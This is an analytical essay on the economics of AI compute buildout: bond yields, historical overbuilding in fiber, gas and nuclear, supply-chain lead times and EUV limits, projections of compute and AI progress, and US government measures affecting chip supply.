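AI could make the economy grow while making many savers poorer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, because workers who expect AI to replace them want safe savings. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI agents wrote under the direction of a Federal Reserve Board economist, applies a similar idea to shares. Investors may pay extra for AI stocks as insurance against AI taking away their income, so high share prices could partly reflect fear of that loss.

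Another explanation is that faster growth makes the government a safer borrower. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, James Paron and their co-author use Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government loses $572 billion of revenue and saves only $43 billion on mandatory spending. Faster growth has the reverse effect, and they calculate that an extra 0.1 points a year would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation, because the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases.

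The pattern may also be fragile. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around 24 releases of closed models but rose by about as much around 23 releases of open ones, and the average across all releases was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's later result.

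Professional investors also disagree about whether AI raises or lowers interest rates. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) reads high long-term yields as a sign that markets expect AI to speed up growth. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* points to the falls in yields around model releases and suggests that AI may lower rates for some years. It attributes about half of the falls to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds.

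Bond yields therefore can't confirm or refute the forecasts behind the data centers. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year, which would add about five points to the interest rate under the simple rule above. But in the model the rate rises by only about half a point, because people who are very unsure how AI will turn out save more in case it goes badly.

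## What earlier building booms show about forecast errors

Forecasts similar to those behind AI data centers have been wrong in well-documented cases, though bond yields can't show whether the AI forecasts are right. American companies and utilities built too many fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s and too many gas plants around 2000, and in the 1970s they started building nuclear plants they did not need.

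### Internet traffic and the fiber glut

In 1998 the US Commerce Department wrote that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002) traced the figure to UUNet, a network company owned by WorldCom. People familiar with UUNet said it routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom denied misleading anyone and said the number referred to the capacity of its network, which it was expanding to keep up with orders. Other companies mistook WorldCom's expansion for a measure of demand and expanded their own networks.

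The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days implied 12.5-fold growth a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* found that traffic had grown at about that rate in 1995 and 1996, but had only doubled each year since 1997. Over three years, 12.5-fold annual growth multiplies traffic by about 2,000, while annual doubling multiplies it by eight. Nobody built for a 2,000-fold increase, but the claim made almost any amount of fiber look like a safe investment. In 2000 the head of Level 3, a network builder, cited it to financial analysts as proof that supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

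Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, used simple arithmetic to show that internet traffic could not have been doubling every three months. According to public statistics, traffic was about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If it had doubled every three months for the next six years, each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

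Some investors believed new capacity would create its own demand. A Salomon Smith Barney analyst compared bandwidth to an attic, which always fills up. Odlyzko had data on this from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, which tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States at the end of 1998. Traffic growth sped up briefly, then returned to its usual rate. Between 1996 and 2001, the link's capacity grew by 165% a year and its traffic by 88%.

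In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, outdated estimates of traffic growth were a bigger problem than lead times. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn 2004) found that companies added most of their route miles between 1998 and 2000, which suggests that a national network took two or three years to build. Traffic growth had already slowed before most of this work began, but few internet companies published their traffic, so builders kept using an old growth rate.

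By September 2002, most long-haul data companies had filed for bankruptcy. Only 2.7% of the installed fiber was in use, and prices had fallen 88% in two years. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) repeats Odlyzko's estimate that companies spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere. The losses fell on shareholders and lenders. Noam (2006) put the industry's worldwide debt at over $1 trillion and its stock market losses at $4 trillion.

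Hogendorn disputes how much of this was physical waste. More than half of the new mileage came from companies swapping and leasing access to each other's routes. If two companies each build half a national network and swap access, both can report a whole one. He concluded that companies had not dug too many routes, which is compatible with the 2.7% figure because each route holds many strands of glass.

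The unused strands could be put to use later, as traffic grew. Starting from 2.7% use, traffic that doubled every year would fill them in about five years, and traffic growing at 40% a year, WorldCom's estimate for 2003, would take almost 11. eWeek's *Study* reported the consultancy TeleChoice's much more hopeful forecast that customers could use all the fiber as early as 2003 or 2004. Meanwhile, companies that came out of bankruptcy without their old debts could sell capacity cheaply.

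### Computers and half of America's electricity

A similar error reached the electricity industry. In May 1999 Forbes published an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), which estimated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and all computing used 13%, and he expected computing's share to reach half within a decade. He had written the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association.

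Jonathan Koomey of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked Mills's assumptions against measurements. Mills had assumed that a PC and monitor drew 1,000 watts, but they drew 150 to 200. In his 2000 rebuttal, Koomey estimated that all office, telecom and network equipment accounted for about 3% of electricity use, including the power needed to manufacture it. Growth in national electricity sales had also slowed, from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year since, while internet use soared.

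Koomey was right for a long time. *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* summarizes a Berkeley Lab report that found data centers still used only about 1.8% of American electricity in 2014. But demand passed the report's 2020 forecast two years early. Koomey is also skeptical of today's load forecasts, and thinks utilities have selfish reasons for talking of a crisis. He may be right about their motives, but his correction of Mills is not evidence about AI data centers, whose electricity use has already grown much faster than PCs' did.

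### Gas plants for a shortage that ended

Starting in the mid-1990s, 22 American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Independent companies rushed to build gas plants, which took two to three years, about half what a new gas plant takes today. Shortages in California in 2000 and 2001 strengthened the case for building. Calpine, one of the largest builders, expected the country to be short of power until 2005, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Slumping prices don't deter electric producers' construction plans*. One of its executives thought rivals would have to scrap their plans as lenders tightened credit.

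Calpine's rivals were also planning new plants. Schaal's *Why it happened?* counted 380 GW of proposed US plants in 2001, when the country had 750 GW of capacity and demand was growing 2–3% a year. The proposals would have covered 14 to 21 years of growth. In September 2000, Project Finance's *US Heading For Merchant Plant Overdevelopment* had already warned of a glut. It noted that electricity marketers were signing 20- to 30-year purchase agreements, which reassured the banks that lent to developers.

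New plant capacity peaked at 77 GW in 2002, and by July of that year developers had canceled or postponed another 82 GW, according to a consultant's estimate in the Los Angeles Times (2002). Hill (2016), in *Excessive Entry and Investment in Deregulated Markets*, puts the net addition of gas capacity between 1999 and 2006 at over 250 GW, at a cost of more than $240 billion. States that had opened their markets built far more than the others, even after he allowed for differences in demand and prices. He blames poor coordination, because regulated utilities had known about every plant in their areas, while independent developers could not see what their competitors were planning and tended to treat competitors' entry as a sign that the market was profitable.

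The demand forecast was only part of what went wrong. Gas prices rose, Enron collapsed and lenders withdrew. Calpine filed for bankruptcy in December 2005 with 27 GW of plants, nearly all gas-fired. ENR's *As Independent Merchants Reorganize, Power Market Sees Sparks Fly* describes the bankruptcy as the latest in a cascade of such failures.

Other owners and customers went on using the plants, so Hill estimates the loss to society at $11.2 billion, less than 5% of what investors spent. Watson (2021) reports that since 2015 owners had retired only about 5.6 GW of capacity dating from 1991 or later.

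### The Northwest's five nuclear plants

In the early 1970s, utilities in the Pacific Northwest expected electricity use to keep growing at its historical 7% a year. Use grew by about 4% a year over the decade, which left the forecast for 1980 a third too high. By 1983 the expected growth rate for 1980 to 2000 was 2%, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983).

Small utilities often had no forecasters, so Bonneville, the federal agency that sold them power from the region's dams, made their forecasts for them. The utilities sent these forecasts to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville. The total looked as if many utilities had reached it independently, although Bonneville had made some of the forecasts itself. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning body that Congress created in 1980, describes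 the arrangement as circular.

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, set out to build five nuclear plants. In July 1976, 88 utilities signed take-or-pay contracts for plants 4 and 5, which the Supply System planned to finish in 1982 and 1984. Seattle did not sign, after an independent study ordered by its city council found that saving energy would cover much of the city's needs and that people would use less electricity as its price rose.

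The other utilities had assumed that electricity was too cheap for customers to care about the price. The estimated cost of all five plants rose from about $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. Bonneville passed on the cost of the first three, and its wholesale price quadrupled between 1979 and 1983. Customers responded by using less electricity, so the cost of the plants helped to reduce the demand that was supposed to pay for them.

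By 1981, 45 cents of every dollar that the Supply System borrowed for plants 4 and 5 went to interest. The Supply System canceled both plants in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the contracts, and two months later the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. The SEC (1988) called it the largest default of publicly issued securities until then.

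The bondholders of plants 4 and 5 bore much of the loss. For the first three plants, the courts upheld Bonneville's guarantee, so its customers will be paying for them until 2044. Only plant 2 opened, in 1984, 13 years after utilities signed for it, and it still runs. Work on plants 1 and 3 stopped when they were about two thirds and three quarters complete.

### Comparing the errors

| Case | Forecast | What happened | Lead time | Who lost | What became of the assets |
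|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber, late 1990s | Traffic doubles every 100 days | It doubled about once a year | About 2–3 years | Shareholders and lenders | New owners sold the capacity cheaply |
| Gas plants, 1999–2003 | Shortage until 2005 | Surplus in many regions by 2002 | 2–3 years | Shareholders and lenders of independent producers | Most kept running |
| Northwest nuclear, 1970s | Demand grows 7% a year | It grew 4% a year | 6–8 years planned, 13 for the plant that opened | Bondholders and electricity customers | One of five opened |
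| Computer electricity, 1999 | Half of US use within a decade | About 3% in 2000 | No specific project | Nobody directly | None |

The size of a forecast error is a poor guide to the damage it does. The nuclear forecast was too high by a third after ten years, and it led to four unfinished plants that never produced power. The fiber claim was wrong by a factor of hundreds, but the cables still worked. Lead times explain much of the difference, since a two-year project is usually finished before its owner runs out of money.

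### A glut of chips would be shorter but costlier

Unlike fiber, AI chips lose their value too quickly to sit unused until demand grows. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts the useful life of most AI chips at three to five years. If a one-gigawatt data center filled up five years late, the building would have about 15 years left, but its $22 billion of chips would have lost nearly all their value. The article also cites an estimate by David Cahn, a venture capitalist at Sequoia, that AI infrastructure from 2023 and 2024 needs $800 billion of sales over its life to earn a good return. Most of those chips will reach the end of their useful lives by 2029.

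A short life also helps to end a glut, because owners can stop replacing old chips. By contrast, nearly all the gas plants of 2002 were still there two decades later. If a company had bought the same number of chips every year, and each lasted five years, two fifths of its capacity would disappear within two years of its last order. But during a boom most chips are new. If purchases had doubled every year, only a tenth of the capacity would disappear in that time, and the glut would last much longer.

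A builder can reduce the risk from a wrong forecast by ordering the short-lived parts late. Fiber companies left strands dark until customers appeared, and only then bought the lasers and switches to light them. Anthropic similarly plans to secure buildings now and commit to chips later.

### Profits protect the builders, not their customers

Fiber companies and gas plant developers depended on outside money. Today's largest builders pay for most of their spending from operating cash flow, according to Colter Lewis' *The Capex Cycle* (2026). A bad forecast would hurt their profits but probably not bankrupt them or force them to sell data centers at any price.

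Their customers and suppliers are less secure. Much of the demand comes from AI labs that need new investment to pay their bills, and smaller cloud companies borrow heavily to serve them. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) compares Nvidia's support for its customers with the financing that Lucent, an equipment maker, gave telecom companies during the fiber boom. Long contracts do not remove this weakness. The gas developers' banks also relied on contracts, and the Northwest's bondholders had take-or-pay promises from 88 utilities.

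Lenders helped end the gas boom by refusing more credit. A company that pays for construction from its own profits can keep building on a bad forecast for longer, though its shareholders may eventually object.

### Forecasts were too low before the gas bust

Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too low, as TSMC's year of upward revisions shows. Exceeding forecasts is better than missing them, but it also happened in the gas boom. The table gives the US Energy Information Administration's forecasts of US capacity in 2010 in efficient gas plants, the main type developers were building.

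| Forecast published | Capacity expected in 2010 |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 45 GW |
| 1999 | 126 GW |
| 2000 | 93 GW |
| 2002 | 140 GW |
| Actual | 239 GW |

The forecasters underestimated construction, while developers overestimated what the plants would earn. TSMC's forecasts are similarly limited as a guide to earnings, because its chips go to companies that are building data centers. Rising chip sales show that construction is going faster than expected, but they are weak evidence of whether users will pay for it.

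The labs' revenue is stronger evidence, since it comes from users. Anthropic beat its own plan for tenfold growth. But internet traffic was real demand too, and it grew roughly tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996 before growth slowed. Anthropic's third-quarter growth of 47% would mean nearly fivefold growth if sustained for a year, but it is a third of the previous quarter's rate.

Investors in AI can see such a change sooner than fiber investors could, because Anthropic now publishes its revenue. That helps with orders not yet placed, but a company that learns in 2027 that demand has slowed will still receive much of the capacity it ordered for 2028.

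## How lead times limit and lock in the growth of compute

A company that finds in 2027 that it ordered too little capacity for 2028 will struggle to get more, however much it offers to pay. The problem gets worse as the company grows, because larger orders depend on slower parts of the supply chain. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that this would soon slow the growth of compute.

### Larger steps take longer

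The hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a site a thousand times larger would cost about $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. Epoch AI expects investors to raise spending about tenfold, then see how much the resulting products earn before deciding on the next tenfold increase.

Each increase also takes longer to build. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for a single lab.

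| What limits the lab | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

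Epoch AI's best guess from these figures is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. It also mentions eight months, and says the true figure could be as low as four months.

### From 2030 to 2035

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. A trillion dollars is 67 times as much, so at that rate it would take

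ln(67) / ln(2.2) = 5.3 years,

which ends in late 2030. An increase of 67 times is 1.8 tenfold steps. One extra year for each step moves the date to 2032, but Epoch AI's estimate is around 2035, because it says the delays accumulate.

How much lead times slow the growth of compute depends on when investors order each step. Investors who order the next step before the last one opens lose only the extra year per step, while those who wait for each step to open lose the full lead time every time. Epoch AI's estimates imply that investors who wait would take about four years to reach $150 billion and about five more to reach $1 trillion, in 2034. Spending a few months judging the results of the first step would push that to 2035.

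| How investors order | Years to $1 trillion | Date | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead times stay the same | 5.3 | Late 2030 | 2.2x |
| They order early, and each step adds eight months | 6.5 | Early 2032 | 1.9x |
| They order early, and each step adds a year | 7.2 | Second half of 2032 | 1.8x |
| They wait for each step to open | 9 to 9.5 | 2034 to 2035 | 1.6x |

The 2035 date is therefore mostly a prediction about how cautious investors will be. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, but it named several things that could weaken this prediction. Better tests might show what an AI system will earn before anyone deploys it, developers could apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for speed with an "AI Manhattan Project".

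### The first year after the forecast

The labs have since grown faster than the 2.2-fold rate in Epoch AI's calculation. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The largest technology companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending without waiting for each expansion to open, and much of what they ordered earlier is still under construction. These companies could judge demand sooner than Epoch AI assumed, because Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter using mostly existing compute.

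The industry as a whole is growing more slowly than the two labs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's older estimate, that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, includes the surge of 2023. The largest single data center has also grown about 3.3-fold a year, with the record doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

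A lab that grows fourfold a year in an industry growing 2.5-fold is taking capacity from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share was 20% and these growth rates continued, it would reach 100% around the middle of 2029. The date could be later, because part of the growth in their spending comes from higher prices. Rents for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

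After that, the labs could grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require the world's AI capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It doubts this is possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Money may become a limit before then. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers' capex will pass $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed five large companies' capex on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If companies have to borrow for new data centers, lenders may insist on seeing results first.

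The evidence so far suggests that investors do not wait. It is much less informative about lead times at the largest scale, because no single lab has yet needed $300 billion worth of compute.

### Amodei's 300 gigawatts

In his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei roughly estimated that the whole industry was building 10–15 GW of compute in 2026 and that the amount built would about triple each year, to 30–40 GW in 2027, perhaps 100 GW in 2028 and perhaps 300 GW in 2029. At his estimate of $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, the capacity from those four years would cost $4–7 trillion a year.

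Chip factories set one limit on the growth of compute. A month later, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel worked out how many of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines a gigawatt of AI compute requires. He founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, and is not the podcaster who interviewed both men.

One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometer process and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips a year takes about 3.5 machines.

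Dylan Patel counted 250 to 300 EUV machines in use and expected ASML to add about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. The last column of the table shows the number of machines at the end of each year divided by 3.5, assuming that ASML adds 90 in 2028 and 95 in 2029 and that none of the machines make chips for phones or computers.

The middle column continues the current trend. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold, so better chips account for a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, a 2.5-fold increase in computing capacity requires about 1.9 times as many gigawatts.

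| Year | Amodei's projection | Current trend from the same start | Most that EUV machines allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | 10–15 GW | About 100 GW |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | 19–28 GW | About 120 GW |
| 2028 | 100 GW | 35–53 GW | About 145 GW |
| 2029 | 300 GW | 66–99 GW | About 175 GW |

Amodei's figure for 2028 would take about two thirds of the world's EUV machines, and his figure for 2029 would take 70% more machines than there will be. The limit could be higher, because Dylan Patel left out improvements in the machines' speed and ASML has since announced an expansion for 2028. But these would have to add a great deal to make 300 GW possible in 2029. The trend column may be too low, since Patel put the 2026 additions at about 20 GW in the United States alone. Starting from 20 GW, the same trend reaches about 130 GW in 2029.

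Electricity is a less rigid limit. A data center needs 20–30% more power than its computers use, so 100 GW of compute needs 120–130 GW of supply. SemiAnalysis estimates that the three big turbine makers could produce about 60 GW of turbines a year for all their customers. If data centers got a third of that, they would need at least 100 GW from other sources.

Dylan Patel thinks they can. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment, including makers of ship engines and fuel cells, that together have hundreds of gigawatts of data center orders. Power from this equipment costs more, but doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an Nvidia H100 chip only from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. He also argues that the American grid has spare capacity on all but the hottest days, and that batteries and rarely used plants could free about 200 gigawatts of it,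 though the regulation would be difficult.

I think he is right that chips are the harder limit, but some of those orders may be duplicates, as many grid requests are. Workers may be scarce too. About 5,000 people worked on a 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, so building 100 GW with the same number of workers per gigawatt would take more than 400,000.

### The ceiling for the next few years

Amodei told Patel that he had not signed for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 partly because "it can't be produced." Chips for 2027 have to come from existing fabs, since TSMC's current spending is mostly for later years.

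Memory production is just as slow to expand. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. According to Dylan Patel, they started again only after prices rose, and will have few new buildings to put machines in until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, more spending can do little to increase supply and will mainly affect who gets the chips.

Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to be the main limit on the growth of compute from about 2028. The machines for one gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, compared with around $50 billion for the data center, so their price does not hold back supply. ASML, which makes the machines, depends on more than 10,000 suppliers. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people make the mirrors that focus the light, and training more takes years.

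He also blames the suppliers' forecasts. The labs say how much they need, Nvidia plans for a little less, and each company further up the chain plans for even less. Some of this caution may be sensible, since customers exaggerate their needs and suppliers lose a lot of money on idle factories. But the companies with the longest lead times end up with the lowest forecasts.

An investor who disagrees with them could buy an option. Dylan Patel imagined someone paying ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines in two years, then selling that right once others noticed the shortage. He doubted ASML would agree.

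### The floor

Orders also keep supply from falling far below what companies have planned, partly because of contracts and partly because owners have good reason to finish what they have started. When demand falls, owners compare the income they still expect with the money they have yet to spend, and ignore what they have already spent.

A company would start a one-gigawatt site that costs about $40 billion only if it expected to earn that much back. Once the building and power plant are ready, it has spent $17.5 billion and needs another $22 billion for the chips, so finishing makes sense if it expects to earn more than $22 billion. After the chips are installed, running the site costs about $1.8 billion a year. The owner needs about $11 billion a year to recover all its costs with a 10% return. But it loses less by staying open than by closing as long as income covers the $1.8 billion,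 so the site would still run if rents fell by 80%.

For the same reason, an owner that lost its customer would look for another at a lower price rather than shut the site.

Growth in compute is less locked in where companies have not yet received the chips, because chips are the largest cost and among the last things to arrive, and data center space without them supplies no compute. Nvidia's $279 billion of supply commitments make a sudden fall in chip deliveries in 2027 unlikely, since it would rather sell chips cheaply than pay for ones it can't sell. Deliveries in 2029 could change much more, because many of the orders for that year haven't been placed. Anyone who wants to raise or lower the amount of compute in 2027 or 2028, including a government, has to work mostly with what companies have already ordered.

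### What can still move supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it rests on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. Such a gap raises prices and moves compute to whoever will pay most. Dylan Patel saw labs sign two- to three-year contracts for H100 chips at up to $2.40 an hour, well above the chips' cost of $1.40 an hour.

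High prices also encourage companies to get more out of each chip. Epoch AI found that global capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while global computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

**Chips for other products.** AI companies can get more chips by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Dylan Patel expected smartphone sales, once 1.4 billion a year, to fall to about 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027 as memory got more expensive. But the memory in AI processors takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so wafers moved from phones to AI yield only a quarter to a third as many bits. There is less logic capacity to move, because smartphones now bring in only about a fifth of TSMC's revenue. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, moving half of the smartphone share to AI would give a one-time increase of about 15% in AI output.

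**Faster construction.** Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. Building this quickly helps when chips sit unused for lack of buildings, as some did in 2026, but when chips are scarce, a building that opens early stands empty. Building fabs faster would help more, but nobody has yet shortened the time it takes by much.

Epoch AI suggested that robots might speed up construction and that AI might improve project designs, but called both ideas very speculative. AI is more likely to help soon by improving chip designs and the software that runs on the chips, because better designs can use existing fabs. Memory chips that stack their cells vertically could have a similar effect, since they would need far fewer EUV passes per bit. Memory makers are working on these chips but don't expect to produce them until about the end of the decade.

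### What slower growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how slower compute growth would affect what AI can do. It used time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

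In their model, a lab makes progress by training on more compute and by finding better algorithms. Finding algorithms takes experiments, which also need compute. In the long run this gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Here γ is how much the horizon responds to training compute, λ is how much research speeds up with more experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates for years, the paper treats the factor multiplying compute's growth rate as a constant. Under this assumption, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

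OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. If spending grew only 1.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's 2035 scenario, and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, compute would double every year. If the time horizon kept growing at the same rate as compute, it would also double every year, instead of every seven months.

The paper used OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress toward them would happen at the slower rate.

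To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, time horizons rose roughly as the model predicts, with some flattening at the top. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families. It also tests only the effect of training compute, not whether better algorithms depend on compute too.

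That second assumption is the main point of dispute. The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on the same hardware. Software has improved quickly. Dylan Patel noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is far better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 chip can now do more valuable work than it could three years earlier. But labs found those improvements while their compute was growing fast, so the improvements don't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

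Slower growth would not stop progress in either case. Suppose the industry adds 10, 20 and 40 GW in three successive years and then keeps adding 40 GW a year. Its total capacity would still grow from 70 GW to 190 GW in the next three years, before counting better chips. A lab can also move compute from serving customers to research, though it would lose revenue. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could let labs keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two.

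An appendix to the paper adds researchers to the model, so that better algorithms depend on both experiments and labor. Progress can then continue without more compute if the amount of research labor keeps growing. AI systems could supply that labor, but they need compute too. With a fixed number of chips, the AI workforce can grow only if better software lets each chip do more research. Progress would speed up if each software improvement helped research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it, and would slow down otherwise.

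## Which government measures can change compute growth, and how soon

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a government that slows the growth of compute also slows AI progress. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made an early case for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can copy and send anywhere. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which a government can find and count. It can also keep the chips from a particular buyer, because very few companies make them. Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to use these abilities to learn who is developing advanced AI, steer compute toward useful projects and enforce rules. They also warned that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

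By 2024, governments had acted on few of these ideas apart from the limits on chip sales to China that the United States began imposing in 2022. American officials and lawmakers have since adopted or proposed measures throughout the supply chain.

### Measures at six points in the supply chain

| Point | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt American limits on sales to China | Leaders in Congress have agreed to add it to the annual defense bill | Sales could resume, but machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive |
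| New fabs | A 35% federal tax credit for building fabs in the United States | Law since July 2025, for projects that start by the end of 2026 | Congress can let it lapse, but fabs already started keep it |
| Chip sales | The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China | Leaders in Congress have agreed to add it to the annual defense bill | The ban would last at least 18 months, and sales could resume soon after |
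| Grid connections | Texas halted new data center connections | In force by August, until the grid operator completes an audit | Connections can resume after the audit |
| Data center permits | New York paused state environmental permits | In force since July 14 | The pause lasts up to a year |
| Use of installed chips | The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow | Discussion draft | Officials could lift a limit in a day |

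The export bills are the closest to becoming law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers had moved three of them into the defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. One of the three export bills, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed on December 3. The government still lets Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, to China case by case.

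While chips are scarce, an export ban mostly changes who gets them. Nvidia can sell to an American cloud company whatever it can't sell to China, so the world's total compute stays the same. China's compute would fall below what it would otherwise have been within months, unless its companies found substitutes, smuggled chips in or rented them abroad. If demand elsewhere weakened, Nvidia would have no other buyer for those chips, and the ban would also reduce the world's total.

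The fab tax credit is meant to increase compute. In the earlier foundry example, a 35% credit would cut the cost of an idle slot from $20 to $13 a wafer and raise the best capacity to build from the 41st to the 52nd percentile of the demand forecast. The credit's deadline also gives chipmakers a reason to break ground before January, but none of those fabs will add compute before about 2029.

Lawmakers have mostly tried to make data centers pay more for electricity. According to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that requires state regulators to consider charging data centers for the cost of the electricity they use. That could protect households, but it would hardly affect orders for compute, since power is a small part of what an AI chip costs to run. Texas went further and halted new connections, according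 to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*.

### If each measure took effect in January 2027

To compare the measures on speed alone, suppose that a worldwide rule stopped all activity at one of these points on January 1, 2027. None of the real measures goes that far. The dates below use the lead times from earlier sections.

| What stops | What continues for a while | Compute first falls below its path |
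|---|---|---|
| Running AI on installed chips | Nothing | January 2027, for compute in use |
| Deliveries of AI chips | Buyers install the chips they already have | Within about three months |
| New data center permits | Sites with permits open over the next 12 to 24 months | 2028 |
| Deliveries of chipmaking machines | Fabs bring machines they already have into production, which can take 18 months | About the end of 2028 |
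| Construction of new fabs | Fabs already under way open over the next two to three years | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
| Orders for large gas turbines | Manufacturers fill orders through about 2031, and plants open two years after delivery | About 2033 |

The dates for fabs and machines allow half a year for the missing chips to show up in data centers.

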